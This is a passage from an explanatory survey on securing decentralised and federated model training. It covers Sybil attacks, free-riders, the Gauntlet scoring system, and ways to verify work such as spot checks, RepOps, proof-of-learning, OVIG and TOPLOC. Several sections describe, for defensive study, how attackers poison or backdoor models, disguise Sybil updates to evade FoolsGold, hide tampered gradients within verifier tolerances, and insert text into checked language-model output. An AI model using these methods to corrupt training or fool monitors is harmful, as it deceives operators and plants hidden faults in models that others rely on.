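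Herath and colleagues argue that the sums protect individual updates because seven sums are not enough to solve for ten unknowns. But the sums can still leak partial information. In their example grouping, one group contains participants 1, 6 and 8, and another contains 1, 6 and 9. Server 2 can subtract one sum from the other to get the exact difference between the updates of participants 8 and 9. If participants 1 and 6 collude with server 2, it can recover both updates. Even without collusion, a sum of three updates may not hide much, since the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues worked on an average of four updates.

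Larger groups would protect privacy better but make attackers harder to find. If 20% of participants are dishonest, a random group of three contains no attacker about half the time, but a group of ten contains none only 11% of the time. A single attacker's effect on the group's average also shrinks as the group grows.

DSFL adds little overhead, about 56 milliseconds and 1.1 megabytes per round. The 1.1 megabytes presumably excludes the updates themselves, since an update for the larger test model would be about 45 megabytes. Herath and colleagues tested DSFL with up to 30% malicious participants, who mislabelled their data and reversed their updates. These attacks are fairly crude, and an attacker who knew the scoring method could aim for a score near the median.

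### How noise gives attackers cover

Participants can instead leave their updates visible but add enough noise to make them differentially private. The server can then apply any robust aggregation rule, but the noise makes honest updates vary more, so malicious ones are harder to detect.

In an earlier example, honest updates to one weight averaged +0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Attackers made up 20% of participants and stayed one standard deviation below the average, which moved the weight by −0.01 per round. If every honest participant adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total standard deviation rises to about 0.32. Attackers can now send −0.31 and be just as inconspicuous. The expected change is

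$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times (-0.31) \approx -0.05,$$

so the model moves in the wrong direction five times as fast.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when participants protect their data from the server in this way. Suppose $f$ of $n$ participants are dishonest, each participant has $m$ records, and the model has $d$ weights. Let $\varepsilon$ be the level of differential privacy for a single record, and $G^2$ a limit on how much honest participants' gradients differ. In the worst case, the gap between the final loss and the best possible loss is at least

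$$\widetilde{\Omega}\left(\underbrace{\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2}}_{\text{privacy}} + \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m^2}}_{\text{both together}} + \underbrace{\frac{f}{n}\,G^2}_{\text{robustness}}\right),$$

where $\widetilde{\Omega}$ means "at least a constant multiple of, ignoring logarithms". In words, privacy costs accuracy even if everyone is honest, and dishonest participants cost accuracy even without privacy. Requiring both adds a further cost, which grows with the dishonest share and with stronger privacy. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples both terms that contain it, while doubling every participant's records divides them by four.

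The proof uses the simple task of estimating an average and assumes very strong privacy and a dishonest minority. Allouah and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the bound up to a logarithmic factor for smooth and strongly convex losses.

For large models, the extra term that combining the two adds to the guarantee can be small compared with the term for privacy alone. With $d$ weights and $f$ attackers, the privacy term is $d/f$ times as large as the combined term, or 50,000 times as large for a million weights and 20 attackers. But this requires an unusually good aggregation rule. With the median, the combined term is multiplied by $d$, which makes it $f$ times as large as the privacy term.

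The rule that achieves the better result averages the group of $n-f$ updates that vary least in their most variable direction. With 100 participants and 20 attackers, finding that group might require examining about $5 \times 10^{20}$ groups. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that needing this much computation is a serious limitation.

The conflict arises only when participants don't trust the server. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness help each other when a trusted server adds the noise. One reason is that both require limiting the influence of any single contribution.

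Secure aggregation lets each participant add less noise, because the server sees only the sum. But if participants add the noise before proving that their updates are within a norm bound, the bound still has to be loose enough to allow for it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of a million weights has a norm of about 10. If honest updates have a norm of 1 before noise, the bound has to be above 10 to accept them, so an attacker who adds no noise can send an update with ten times the norm of an honest one.

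## What changes when participants can use many identities or join only for the reward?

Robust aggregation, secure aggregation and random committees all depend on the dishonest share of participants staying below a limit. One party can exceed that limit by joining under many names, which is called a Sybil attack. Taking the median of all updates protects 20 honest participants from an attacker with one account, but not from an attacker with 21 accounts, who controls a majority of the updates.

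A party may also join only for the reward and do as little work as it can. This can waste a federation's money without harming the model, so defences against poisoning often miss it.

### Why nobody can reliably tell identities apart

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, distinguished entities, the parties that own computers, from identities, the names they present to others. A computer that knows the others only through messages can rely on an authority to confirm that two identities belong to different entities. Without an authority, it has to test the identities itself or rely on confirmation from identities it already trusts.

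A test has to demand something that one entity could not do alone. It might require every identity to store a large file of random data, or to solve a puzzle within a time limit. One such puzzle is to find a number that, combined with the challenge, produces a hash ending in 20 binary zeros, which takes about a million attempts. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest permitted participant can pass as ten participants.
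- If the tests happen at different times, an attacker can reuse one machine to pass any number of them.
- If ten existing identities can vouch for a new one, an attacker who controls ten can create as many more as it likes.
- If 100 honest participants don't coordinate when they test newcomers, and ten vouchers are enough, even an attacker with a minimal machine can get ten identities accepted. It shows a different identity to each group of ten.

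These limits hold even in the unusually favourable network Douceur assumes, which delivers every message to everyone within a known time. The paper concludes that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless all entities have nearly the same resources, everyone tests all identities at once, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest entities. Open training is far from meeting the first condition, since one participant may own a single graphics card and another a data centre.

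If each dishonest entity can present $g$ identities, a system that tolerates a dishonest fraction $\varphi$ of identities tolerates only about $\varphi/g$ of entities. Suppose an aggregation rule withstands 20% dishonest identities, and each attacker can run eight identities while each honest party runs one. Three attackers among 100 parties then hold 24 of the 121 identities, or 19.8%, just under the limit.

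Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. A rule of one identity per internet address relies on the organisations that allocate addresses, and a key built into a chip relies on the manufacturer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybils completely, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that the authority issues one identity per entity.

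Sybils can threaten a model's secrecy as well as its quality, because an attacker who joins a pipeline repeatedly can collect the model's stages one by one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* counters this by repeatedly applying random, reversible transformations at the boundaries between stages, so that pieces collected at different times don't fit together. In single-machine simulations, this increased inference latency by about 3%.

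### Counting hardware or stake instead of names

A designer can still limit the attacker's share of something that is expensive to obtain. The assumption in the threat model has to change accordingly:

| What the limit counts | What the designer assumes | How an informed attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The attacker has less than a set share of the computing power | Rents more, or reuses one machine if the tests happen at different times |
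| Stake | The attacker has less than a set share of the money at risk | Buys or borrows tokens, or persuades other holders to delegate theirs |
| Verified people or organisations | The attacker controls less than a set share of members, and the issuer is honest | Hacks or bribes members, or corrupts the issuer |

If each identity has an entry cost, an attacker's budget limits how many they can create. With 90 honest participants and a deposit of \$500 per identity, an attacker needs ten identities to control 10% of the total, which ties up \$5,000. Controlling half takes 90 identities and \$45,000. The attacker gets the deposits back if nobody proves misconduct, so the attack may cost only the use of that money for a few weeks. Higher deposits or demanding hardware requirements make an attack more expensive but also exclude honest participants who can't afford them.

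Stake can be heavily concentrated. Bittensor is a blockchain that pays participants in many separate AI projects, called subnets. Validators score the work, and their votes count in proportion to their stake. In *Bittensor*, Rao describes the network as resistant to collusion by groups holding up to 50% of the stake, assuming no group holds a majority.

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) tested how demanding that assumption is, using records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people could hold that majority.

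Lui and Sun also found that miners' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (about 0.5 to 0.8) than with their performance scores (0.1 to 0.3). Both work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project. Their data ends the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so their figures describe the earlier system.

One proposal caps the stake that counts for each wallet to make majorities harder to assemble. But a large holder who knows about the cap can split the stake among several wallets, so the cap is vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

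*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* states a theorem that splitting an update among $n$ identities earns no extra reward for novelty, while the attacker pays $n$ entry costs. Splitting is then unprofitable if the deposit for each identity is at least as large as the basic reward that identity receives. This comparison understates the gain from splitting if the federation returns deposits but pays the basic reward in every round.

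The formula in the proof sketch also pays each identity according to the length of its piece of the update. These lengths add up to the length of the whole update only if all the pieces point the same way. An attacker could split an update of (2, 0), whose length is 2, into (1, 5) and (1, −5), which still sum to (2, 0) but have a total length of about 10.2. The formula would then pay roughly five times as much for novelty.

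### Can the aggregator recognise Sybils by their updates?

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that an attacker may need only two identities to poison a model. Ten honest participants each held images of a different handwritten digit. An attacker with one identity, using 1s labelled as 7s, made the model classify 36% of 1s as 7s. With a second identity, this rose to 96%, because the attacker's two identities outweighed the only honest participant who held 1s.

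Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that Sybils with a common goal send more similar updates than honest participants do. The server adds up all the updates each participant has sent so far, giving a history $H_i$, and compares the directions of these histories. A participant's initial weight is

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(H_i, H_j).$$

FoolsGold gives a participant less weight the more closely it resembles another participant. Two Sybils with a similarity of 0.95 each get a weight of 0.05, while an honest participant whose closest match is 0.2 gets 0.8. The server then rescales the weights so that the most distinctive participant counts fully, and pushes weights near the extremes towards 0 or 1. It also reduces the penalty for an honest participant who happens to resemble a Sybil. FoolsGold needs no limit on the number of attackers, and it stopped 990 Sybils with the same goal from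 overwhelming ten honest participants.

An attacker who knows the rule can make its identities look different. If it wants two Sybils to send (1, 0) each, it can send (1, 5) from one and (1, −5) from the other. The added 5 and −5 cancel in the sum, but the similarity between the two updates falls from 1 to about −0.92. Fung and colleagues counter this by comparing only the weights that matter most to the model's output. On handwritten digits, this stopped the attack when the comparison used fewer than 10% of the weights, but at 1%, honest participants began to look like colluders.

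They also tested an attacker who sends poisoned updates only when the Sybils' histories are sufficiently different. Under the strictest setting they discuss, the attacker needs at least ten Sybils for every honest participant who opposes it. That is a serious obstacle if identities are hard to obtain, but not if the attacker can create them freely.

FoolsGold also fails to detect a lone attacker, because there are no accomplices whose updates resemble the attacker's. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum. The server must see each participant's update, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. Like Krum, FoolsGold compares every pair of participants, which makes it hard to use in very large federations, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out.

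The FoolsGold defence can leak private data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a participant who wants to know whether someone else trained on a particular record. The participant submits updates designed to resemble those the record would produce. If FoolsGold then reduces that participant's influence, another participant probably has the record.

### A test with hospitals and false hospitals

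*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* compares FoolsGold with a gate that admits only hospitals holding a credential from a trusted issuer. Ten simulated hospitals trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. The table shows the model's scores when ten Sybils join them. The scores measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

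| Defence | Identical random updates | Slightly varied | Strongly varied | Real records, reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Krum | Below 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.46 (with five Sybils) | 0.89 |
| Identity gate | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

An attacker who knows which of the first three defences the server uses can choose updates that defeat it. Sybils defeated FoolsGold by sending strongly varied updates. The honest hospitals were learning the same medical patterns, so their updates looked more alike than the Sybils' did, and FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight. Within 16 rounds of the attack's start, five Sybils had all the weight.

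The gate doesn't depend on the content of updates, so attackers couldn't get past it by varying them. It rejected every false hospital, even when these Sybils made up 60% of those trying to join. But this protection relies on an honest issuer, and the gate did nothing against real hospitals that cheated. When the two largest hospitals reversed their own labels, the average score fell to 0.41. Combining the gate with the median kept the score at 0.89, because the gate kept the two dishonest hospitals in the minority.

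This combination suits hospitals because public authorities already license them. An anonymous federation would have to create an issuer, and would then no longer be strictly permissionless.

### What can a lazy participant send?

Free-riders want the finished model or the reward without doing the work. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish those who lack data or computing power from those who have both but withhold them. Better incentives might persuade those who withhold resources to contribute, but can only keep out those who lack them.

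The simplest way to free-ride is to return the shared model unchanged. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, proved that training still converges on average to the honest participants' model, under simplifying assumptions about the shape of the loss. The unchanged copies slow the averaged model's progress but don't steer it in a wrong direction.

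Suppose honest training closes 20% of the remaining gap to the best model in each round. If free-riders have half the weight in the average, each round closes 10%, and if they have 90% of the weight, each round closes 2%. Closing 90% of the original gap then takes 11 rounds with no free-riders, 22 when they have half the weight, and 114 when they have 90%.

The experiments by Fraboni and colleagues fit this pattern. Five honest participants trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. Adding five free-riders slowed training slightly, while adding 45 made it extremely slow.

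A server can easily spot an unchanged model, so free-riders need a disguise. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, considered two:

- Random numbers of about the same size as an honest update. In one test with 100 participants, a neural network for detecting anomalies rated the fake as the least unusual update of all. A more sophisticated detector caught it.
- The difference between the last two shared models, which is proportional to the average of everyone's previous updates. This can look like real work and may even improve the model, so testing it on validation data may reveal nothing. It also got past the more sophisticated detector when the server scaled down the changes it made in each round. Adding a check on the spread of the numbers helped.

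A participant can also copy someone else's update from the current round. Lin and colleagues treat copying as fraud in their DICE system, even though it may hardly affect the model. If a requester splits \$1,000 per round equally among ten participants and five of them copy, the copiers collect \$500 without doing the work. The requester then pays twice as much for each original update, and honest participants have a reason to start copying too.

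DICE makes it harder for validators to copy each other by having them publish a hash of their results before revealing the results. But this doesn't stop one owner from doing the work once and submitting it under two identities, because that owner knows the result before publishing either hash.

### How Gauntlet scores participants

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a single scoring system designed to deal with copying, duplicate identities and poor work. It runs on Bittensor and is used to train language models on public text. Anyone can register, and a validator decides whose updates count and how much each participant earns.

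The validator starts with an update's effect on the model. It measures the model's loss $L$ on a random sample of text $D$, applies participant $p$'s update $\Delta_p$ with a small step size $\beta$, and measures the loss again:

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p, D).$$

If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.996, the score is 0.004. A harmful update usually has a negative score.

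Copied updates can also reduce the loss, so each participant has to train on its own assigned text in every round. The validator compares the update's score on that text with its score on random text. An honest update should help more with text it has just learned from. A copied one was trained on somebody else's text and should show no such advantage. The validator keeps a running average of the results:

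$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{random}})\big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a participant who passes ten tests in a row raises $\mu$ from 0 to about 0.65. A participant who ignores the assigned text passes about half the tests by chance, and their $\mu$ stays near 0.

These tests take a lot of computation, so the validator applies them to a few participants per round and gives a larger group checks that need less. It looks for updates that are late, missing or in the wrong format. Participants also send two numbers from each block of their model's weights, which show whether they have the current version. Each training step changes every weight by a fixed amount, so the average difference shows roughly how many steps a participant's model is from the validator's, and the limit is three steps. Failing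 any of these checks multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, and five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its previous value.

Loss scores vary greatly from one round to the next, but their order within a round is more consistent. Gauntlet therefore ranks the participants it has tested and feeds the ranks into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A participant's final score is this rating times $\mu$, so a high score requires both useful updates and evidence that the participant used its assigned text.

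To set rewards, the validator subtracts the lowest score from every score, squares the results and divides each square by the sum of the squares. The 15 highest-scoring participants each get one-fifteenth of the weight in the shared update, and the rest get none. According to Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B later used a modified version that gives an update a negative score if it helps more with random text than with assigned text.

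### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Gauntlet's first live run trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds and paid participants in tokens with monetary value. Validators tested about five participants per round.

The finished Gauntlet model did about as well as one that the team trained conventionally with 15 machines. On three standard benchmarks, the Gauntlet model scored 51.0, 71.4 and 59.2, and the conventional model scored 51.0, 71.9 and 58.9. The Gauntlet model may have needed more text. Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that its participants processed 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model. During the first half of the run, the Gauntlet model improved faster per round, which suggests that the rewards led participants to process more text than the standard program required or to tune their settings.

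Such tuning has both benefits and drawbacks, because participants earn money for a high score rather than for a good model. Lidin and colleagues warn that some may send faulty updates in a good-faith attempt to earn more.

The scoring system has two acknowledged weaknesses. Some malicious behaviour may not affect the score, such as a backdoor, which need not raise the loss on ordinary text. A single bad update, such as an enormous one, can also do damage before the score falls. To limit this damage, the system scales all updates to the same length and uses only the sign of the combined change to each weight.

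Sparse testing makes the second weakness worse. If 50 participants were active, a validator that tested five at random each round would reach each one every ten rounds on average. The top 15 always get the checks that need little compute, but a poisoned update would pass those if it had the right format and came from an up-to-date model. Lidin and colleagues simulated a participant who processed twice the usual text and one who was three steps behind. The ratings separated both from an ordinary participant, but neither was trying to deceive the validator.

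Validators have to be honest too. Bittensor combines reward scores from several validators, weighted by stake, but in this run only the validator with the most stake supplied the list of the top 15.

### Do squared rewards discourage Sybils?

Lidin and colleagues square participants' scores to encourage owners to combine their hardware under one identity. Suppose a participant's score is proportional to its hardware. An owner who registers ten GPUs under one identity scores 10 and gets a reward weight of 100. If the owner registers each GPU separately, the ten identities score 1 each and get a combined weight of only 10.

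This works only if scores keep rising fast enough with hardware. If ten times the hardware only doubles the score, one identity using all of it earns 4, while ten identities sharing it earn 10 in total. In general, if the score grows as hardware to the power $a$, splitting earns more whenever $a$ is below one half. In the simulation, doubling the text clearly improved a participant's rating, but this doesn't show how ratings change with ten times the hardware.

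An informed owner may also be able to avoid the choice by using all ten GPUs to compute one update from the assigned texts of ten identities, then submitting slightly different versions under all ten names. The published rules don't appear to exclude this. Each version might score close to 10, for a combined weight of nearly 1,000. The advantage on any one assigned text would be weaker because the update also reflects nine others, so $\mu$ might grow more slowly.

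On an earlier Bittensor subnet, participants each trained a whole model, and whoever trained the best one received the entire reward. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), this encouraged participants to hoard their models instead of sharing them. IOTA instead rewards participants in proportion to their work, so splitting hardware among identities affects their net earnings only through entry costs.

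**Squared rewards do not limit an attacker's influence on the model.** An attacker whose identities earn 8 of the top 15 places controls 53% of the average. That share is too large for robust aggregation to handle, and in practice fewer than eight places may be enough. The attacker needs eight strong participants, which was not hard to achieve in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, where a single H100 data-centre GPU could process more than the standard amount of text per round. The rewards the attacker earns while building up its scores also help pay for the attack.

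Gauntlet therefore relies on the assumption that no attacker can control eight of the 15 best-scoring participants. Whether that holds depends on how much good hardware honest participants bring, and it can change from week to week.

### When is it safe to assume that participants are rational?

Lin and colleagues describe the workers and validators in DICE as untrusted and self-interested, "yet rational". Assuming rationality is sensible for free-riders, because they want something the system controls. A federation can make cheating unprofitable by withholding the reward, keeping the deposit or denying access to the model.

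*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) calls it an open problem to design rewards that account for timing, resist manipulation and are efficient enough to enforce in real time.

Rationality protects the system much less against attackers who profit outside it. A competitor may want the model to fail, and a criminal may want a backdoor in a program that banks will use. Someone could also bet against the federation's token and then sabotage the training. Large stakeholders would normally lose money if the model failed, but such a bet could more than cover the loss.

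In the earlier clinic example, a \$500 deposit and a 10% chance of detection were enough to deter a participant who would save \$50 by skipping the work. If a backdoor is worth \$100,000 to an attacker, deterring them with the same chance of detection requires a deposit of \$1 million. Few honest participants could afford that, and the operator would also have to know in advance what the backdoor was worth. A designer can assume rational participants when setting rewards, but should still protect the model against malicious ones.

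## How can others verify that a participant did the assigned work?

Deposits and withheld rewards deter cheating only if somebody can detect it. The most direct way to check a participant's work is to repeat it. Volunteer computing projects, in which people run scientific computations on their home computers, have done this since around 2000, and their records show how well it works and how much extra computation it takes.

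### Duplicate tasks in volunteer computing

SETI@home used volunteers' computers to search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Some results came back wrong because of overheated processors or software bugs, and others because volunteers wanted credit for work they hadn't done. According to *SETI@home* (2025), the project's own account, the server sent each task to two computers and accepted the result if their results matched. If they didn't, it sent the task to a third computer, and so on until enough results matched.

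One person with two computers could confirm their own false results. To prevent this, the project described in *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) required matching results from computers with different owners: three results in its first year and two after that.

Duplicating every task wastes half of the computing power. SETI@home later reduced the loss to a few percent by gradually exempting computers that had returned several verified results in a row. It still checked these computers at random, and one that failed a check lost its exemption until it had returned several valid results. *BOINC* (2019), which describes the software behind this and many similar projects, explains that the server keeps a separate record for each program on each computer, because a machine can be reliable when using its main processor but not its graphics card.

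Matching results prove little if the answer is easy to guess. When a project tests whether numbers are prime, for example, a cheat can return the usual answer every time and nearly always match. The project can prevent this by also requiring some output that depends on the intermediate steps.

There are few records of how often volunteers cheat. In *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*, Biersdorfer (2001) reported that volunteers appeared to have tampered with fewer than 1% of SETI@home's tasks. Even so, the project's coordinator, David Anderson, estimated that in some months half of its resources went into catching cheats.

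*Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (Kondo, Araujo and colleagues, 2006) measured errors from any cause on about 600 computers over three months. On average, 0.2% of a computer's results were wrong, and the highest error rate for any computer was 9.8%. About 35% of the computers returned at least one bad result. The researchers checked only for invalid formats and impossible values, so they would have missed a plausible fake.

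The worst tenth of the computers with errors produced 70% of the bad results. Banning that tenth would have removed less than 5% of the project's valid output, whereas banning every computer that ever made an error would have removed about 40%. An open federation that expels participants after one bad result could therefore lose many honest ones.

Duplicating tasks also stops working when many participants collude. If colluders control 20% of the computers and agree on their false answers, a project that accepts the first two matching results will accept a false answer on about 10% of tasks. If it waits for six matching results, it will still accept a false answer on more than 1%.

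### How likely is a cheat to escape?

Spot checks repeat only a random sample of the work. Suppose an operator checks a share $p$ of tasks and a participant fakes a share $q$, both at random. The chance that a given task is both faked and checked is $pq$, so the chance of escaping detection over $N$ tasks is

$$(1-pq)^N.$$

If the operator checks 5% of 500 tasks, a participant who fakes 10% of them escapes with a probability of $(1 - 0.05 \times 0.10)^{500}$, or about 8%. The result is very different for someone who rarely cheats:

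| Share of the 500 tasks faked | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|
| All | Practically zero |
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 78% |
| A single task | 95% |

Spot checks therefore deter free-riders, who have to cheat often to save much work. They offer little protection against attacks that need only one harmful update, such as the model replacement attack described earlier. To catch a single bad update 90% of the time, the operator has to check 90% of all updates.

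Checking participants less often once they have a good record lets an attacker do honest work until checks become rare and then send a harmful update. SETI@home could accept that risk because one false result among millions did little harm, and a project can discard a cheater's earlier results after catching the cheater. In training, later updates build on the bad one, so the operator has to redo them too.

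Spot checks also depend on identities that are hard to replace. In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta points out that a saboteur can do a little work, leave, and rejoin under a new name before they are likely to be checked.

Sarmenta also found that combining spot checks with duplicate tasks takes much less work than duplication alone. The server estimates how likely each result is to be correct from the number of matching answers and the spot-check records of the computers that produced them, and repeats the task until the estimate is high enough. In simulations where 20% of participants were saboteurs, keeping errors to one in a million took about three times the original work, whereas duplication alone would have taken more than 32 times.

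### Why honest GPUs disagree

To repeat a training task, a verifier needs the same starting weights, data, settings and random seeds, so the data can't be kept private from the verifier. Even with identical inputs, two honest participants may compute different results.

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds 1.004 back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. If it first adds the two small numbers, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and different models of GPU split them differently.

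SETI@home accepted small differences between results, such as 1% in a signal's power. For simulations in which small differences grow, *BOINC* describes a server that sends copies of a task only to computers with similar hardware and software, which give identical results. A federation could do the same with GPUs, but then only participants with similar GPUs could check one another's work.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

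*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library, RepOps, that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order, so honest trainers get results that match to the last bit. A client can then give the same job to two or more trainers and accept the result if their results match. If they don't, a referee with little computing power can find out who is wrong.

Suppose two trainers each run 8,000 steps from the same starting weights and report different models. The dispute proceeds as follows:

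1. Each trainer sends the referee fingerprints of 20 checkpoints, taken every 400 steps. The referee finds the first that differ.
2. The trainers repeat those 400 steps and send 20 new fingerprints, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps.
3. They repeat these 20 steps and send a fingerprint for each, which identifies the first step they disagree about.
4. They send fingerprints for every operation within that step. The referee finds the first operation that differs.
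5. The referee checks whether both trainers used the right operation and inputs. If they did, it carries out that one operation itself and compares the result.

The trainers repeat only about 5% of the run, and the last step takes the referee about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee always reaches the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. But if every trainer is dishonest, the referee still accepts one of their results, and if they all agree on a false result, no dispute begins.

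This method more than doubles the computation, because at least two trainers do the whole job and RepOps makes each of them slower:

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 1-billion-weight Llama model | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| The same | T4 (16 GB) | 374% |
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | A100 (40 GB) | 312% |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

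In the first case, two trainers together need about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run. The tests used 32-bit numbers because fewer GPUs follow the same rounding standard at lower precision. Large models usually train faster with shorter numbers, so the real slowdown could be greater. When it was published, RepOps worked only for programs on a single GPU, which excludes participants who split a large model across several.

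### Proof-of-learning and how it failed

A verifier can instead accept a replay that approximately matches the participant's result. In proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, the participant saves checkpoints and records which examples it used. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the work if its weights are close to those the participant saved. To save computation, it repeats only the segments in which the weights changed most, assuming that honest training produces small changes.

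Attackers can exploit both shortcuts. A participant who knows how the verifier chooses segments can keep its dishonest changes small enough to avoid a replay. Any tolerance for rounding also lets through deliberate changes that fall within it. Arun and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on this method and a related one, and conclude that such methods may suit only low-value tasks.

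Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much room the tolerance leaves. Their attacker wanted the model to give a wrong answer to chosen inputs, and added as much of a harmful gradient as the distance check allowed. The table shows how often the attack succeeded as the distance between checkpoints grew:

| Model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
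| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Rounding differences add up over long intervals between checkpoints, so the verifier has to tolerate a larger total difference. Saving a checkpoint after every step would help with some models, but it would take an enormous amount of storage.

Su and colleagues' own system, OVIG, compares gradients instead of weights. It checks the whole range of differences because a single distance can hide a large change to a few entries. The team set the limits at three times the differences they measured between honest runs on ten types of GPU. The same attack never succeeded against OVIG, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. OVIG also caught participants who skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient or secretly trained at lower precision. It wrongly rejected at most 1.1%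 of honest intervals.

In an OVIG audit, the participant first publishes fingerprints of all its checkpoints, and a committee then repeats intervals chosen by a random draw. In a run of a million steps with 2,000 per interval, auditing 5% means repeating 25 of 500 intervals. Su and colleagues estimate that this adds 14.3% to the computation with five committee members. Five members repeating 5% of the steps each would normally add about 25%, so the replays may run faster than the original training, or the estimate may leave out some work. The participant stores 46 gigabytes of checkpoints, compared with 91 terabytes if it saved every step.

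These figures come from fine-tuning only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. The method also assumes that most committee members are honest and that participants are rational. It offers no privacy, because the committee needs the training data.

The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that the committee opens. In a separate test, Su and colleagues chose ten inputs for each of two models and tampered with 100 of 10,000 training steps per input. The tampering produced the intended wrong answer every time. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the tampering. If the 100 steps for one input all fall within one interval, an audit of 5% of intervals misses them 95% of the time.

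The operator can partly compensate for rare audits by requiring larger deposits. In Su and colleagues' example, the participant must deposit about \$490 if the committee audits 5% of intervals and about \$2,440 if it audits 1%.

### Checking a language model's answers

In the reinforcement learning federations described earlier, participants send answers that a language model has generated. These are much easier to check than training. The model generates an answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. A verifier who has the finished answer can process all the tokens in parallel, which uses a GPU far more efficiently.

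TOPLOC, the method used in the open training run INTELLECT-2, checks whether a participant ran the assigned model. As the participant generates an answer, TOPLOC records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses each record to 258 bytes. The verifier then runs the assigned model over the question and answer and compares the activations with the record. If the participant used a smaller model, the activations should differ by more than rounding would cause.

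*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) objects that TOPLOC needs a trusted party to repeat the computation. It instead uses randomly chosen participants as verifiers and assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest. The paper estimates that a check takes about 1% of the computation needed to generate the answer. However, its formula for this ratio is the question's share of all the tokens, which is 1% only when the answer is 99 times as long as the question and rises to 50% when they are the same length.

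Participants who act as verifiers may be lazy too. If nearly all answers are honest, a verifier who approves everything without checking will nearly always be right. VeriLLM therefore requires verifiers to report randomly selected values from inside the model, which they can obtain only by running it. It also makes jobs for generating and checking answers look the same, so participants can't put effort into only one kind.

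Matching activations show that the participant ran the right model over the text, but not that the model wrote the text. A dishonest participant could insert "All hail to the thief" into an answer, run the model over the altered text and record activations that match. So the verifier also has to check that the model would plausibly have chosen each token, as in the probability check by Blagoev and colleagues.

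### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a participant followed the training program exactly, without anyone repeating the work or seeing the data. That would suit hospitals, which can't let outsiders rerun their model training. It would also detect a single false step, which random audits usually miss.

Producing a proof that the work was done takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original program, according to Arun and colleagues, so proving one hour of training would take over a year on the same hardware. They cite results from 2024 in which proving a single pass through a network with 125 million weights took over a minute, and proving a training step took about 15 minutes. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years. In 2026, Su and colleagues still considered such proofs too computationally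 demanding for routine training of large models.

Proving that an aggregator averaged updates correctly, as described earlier, is far more practical because averaging takes much less computation than training.

### Monitoring a pipeline without repeating the work

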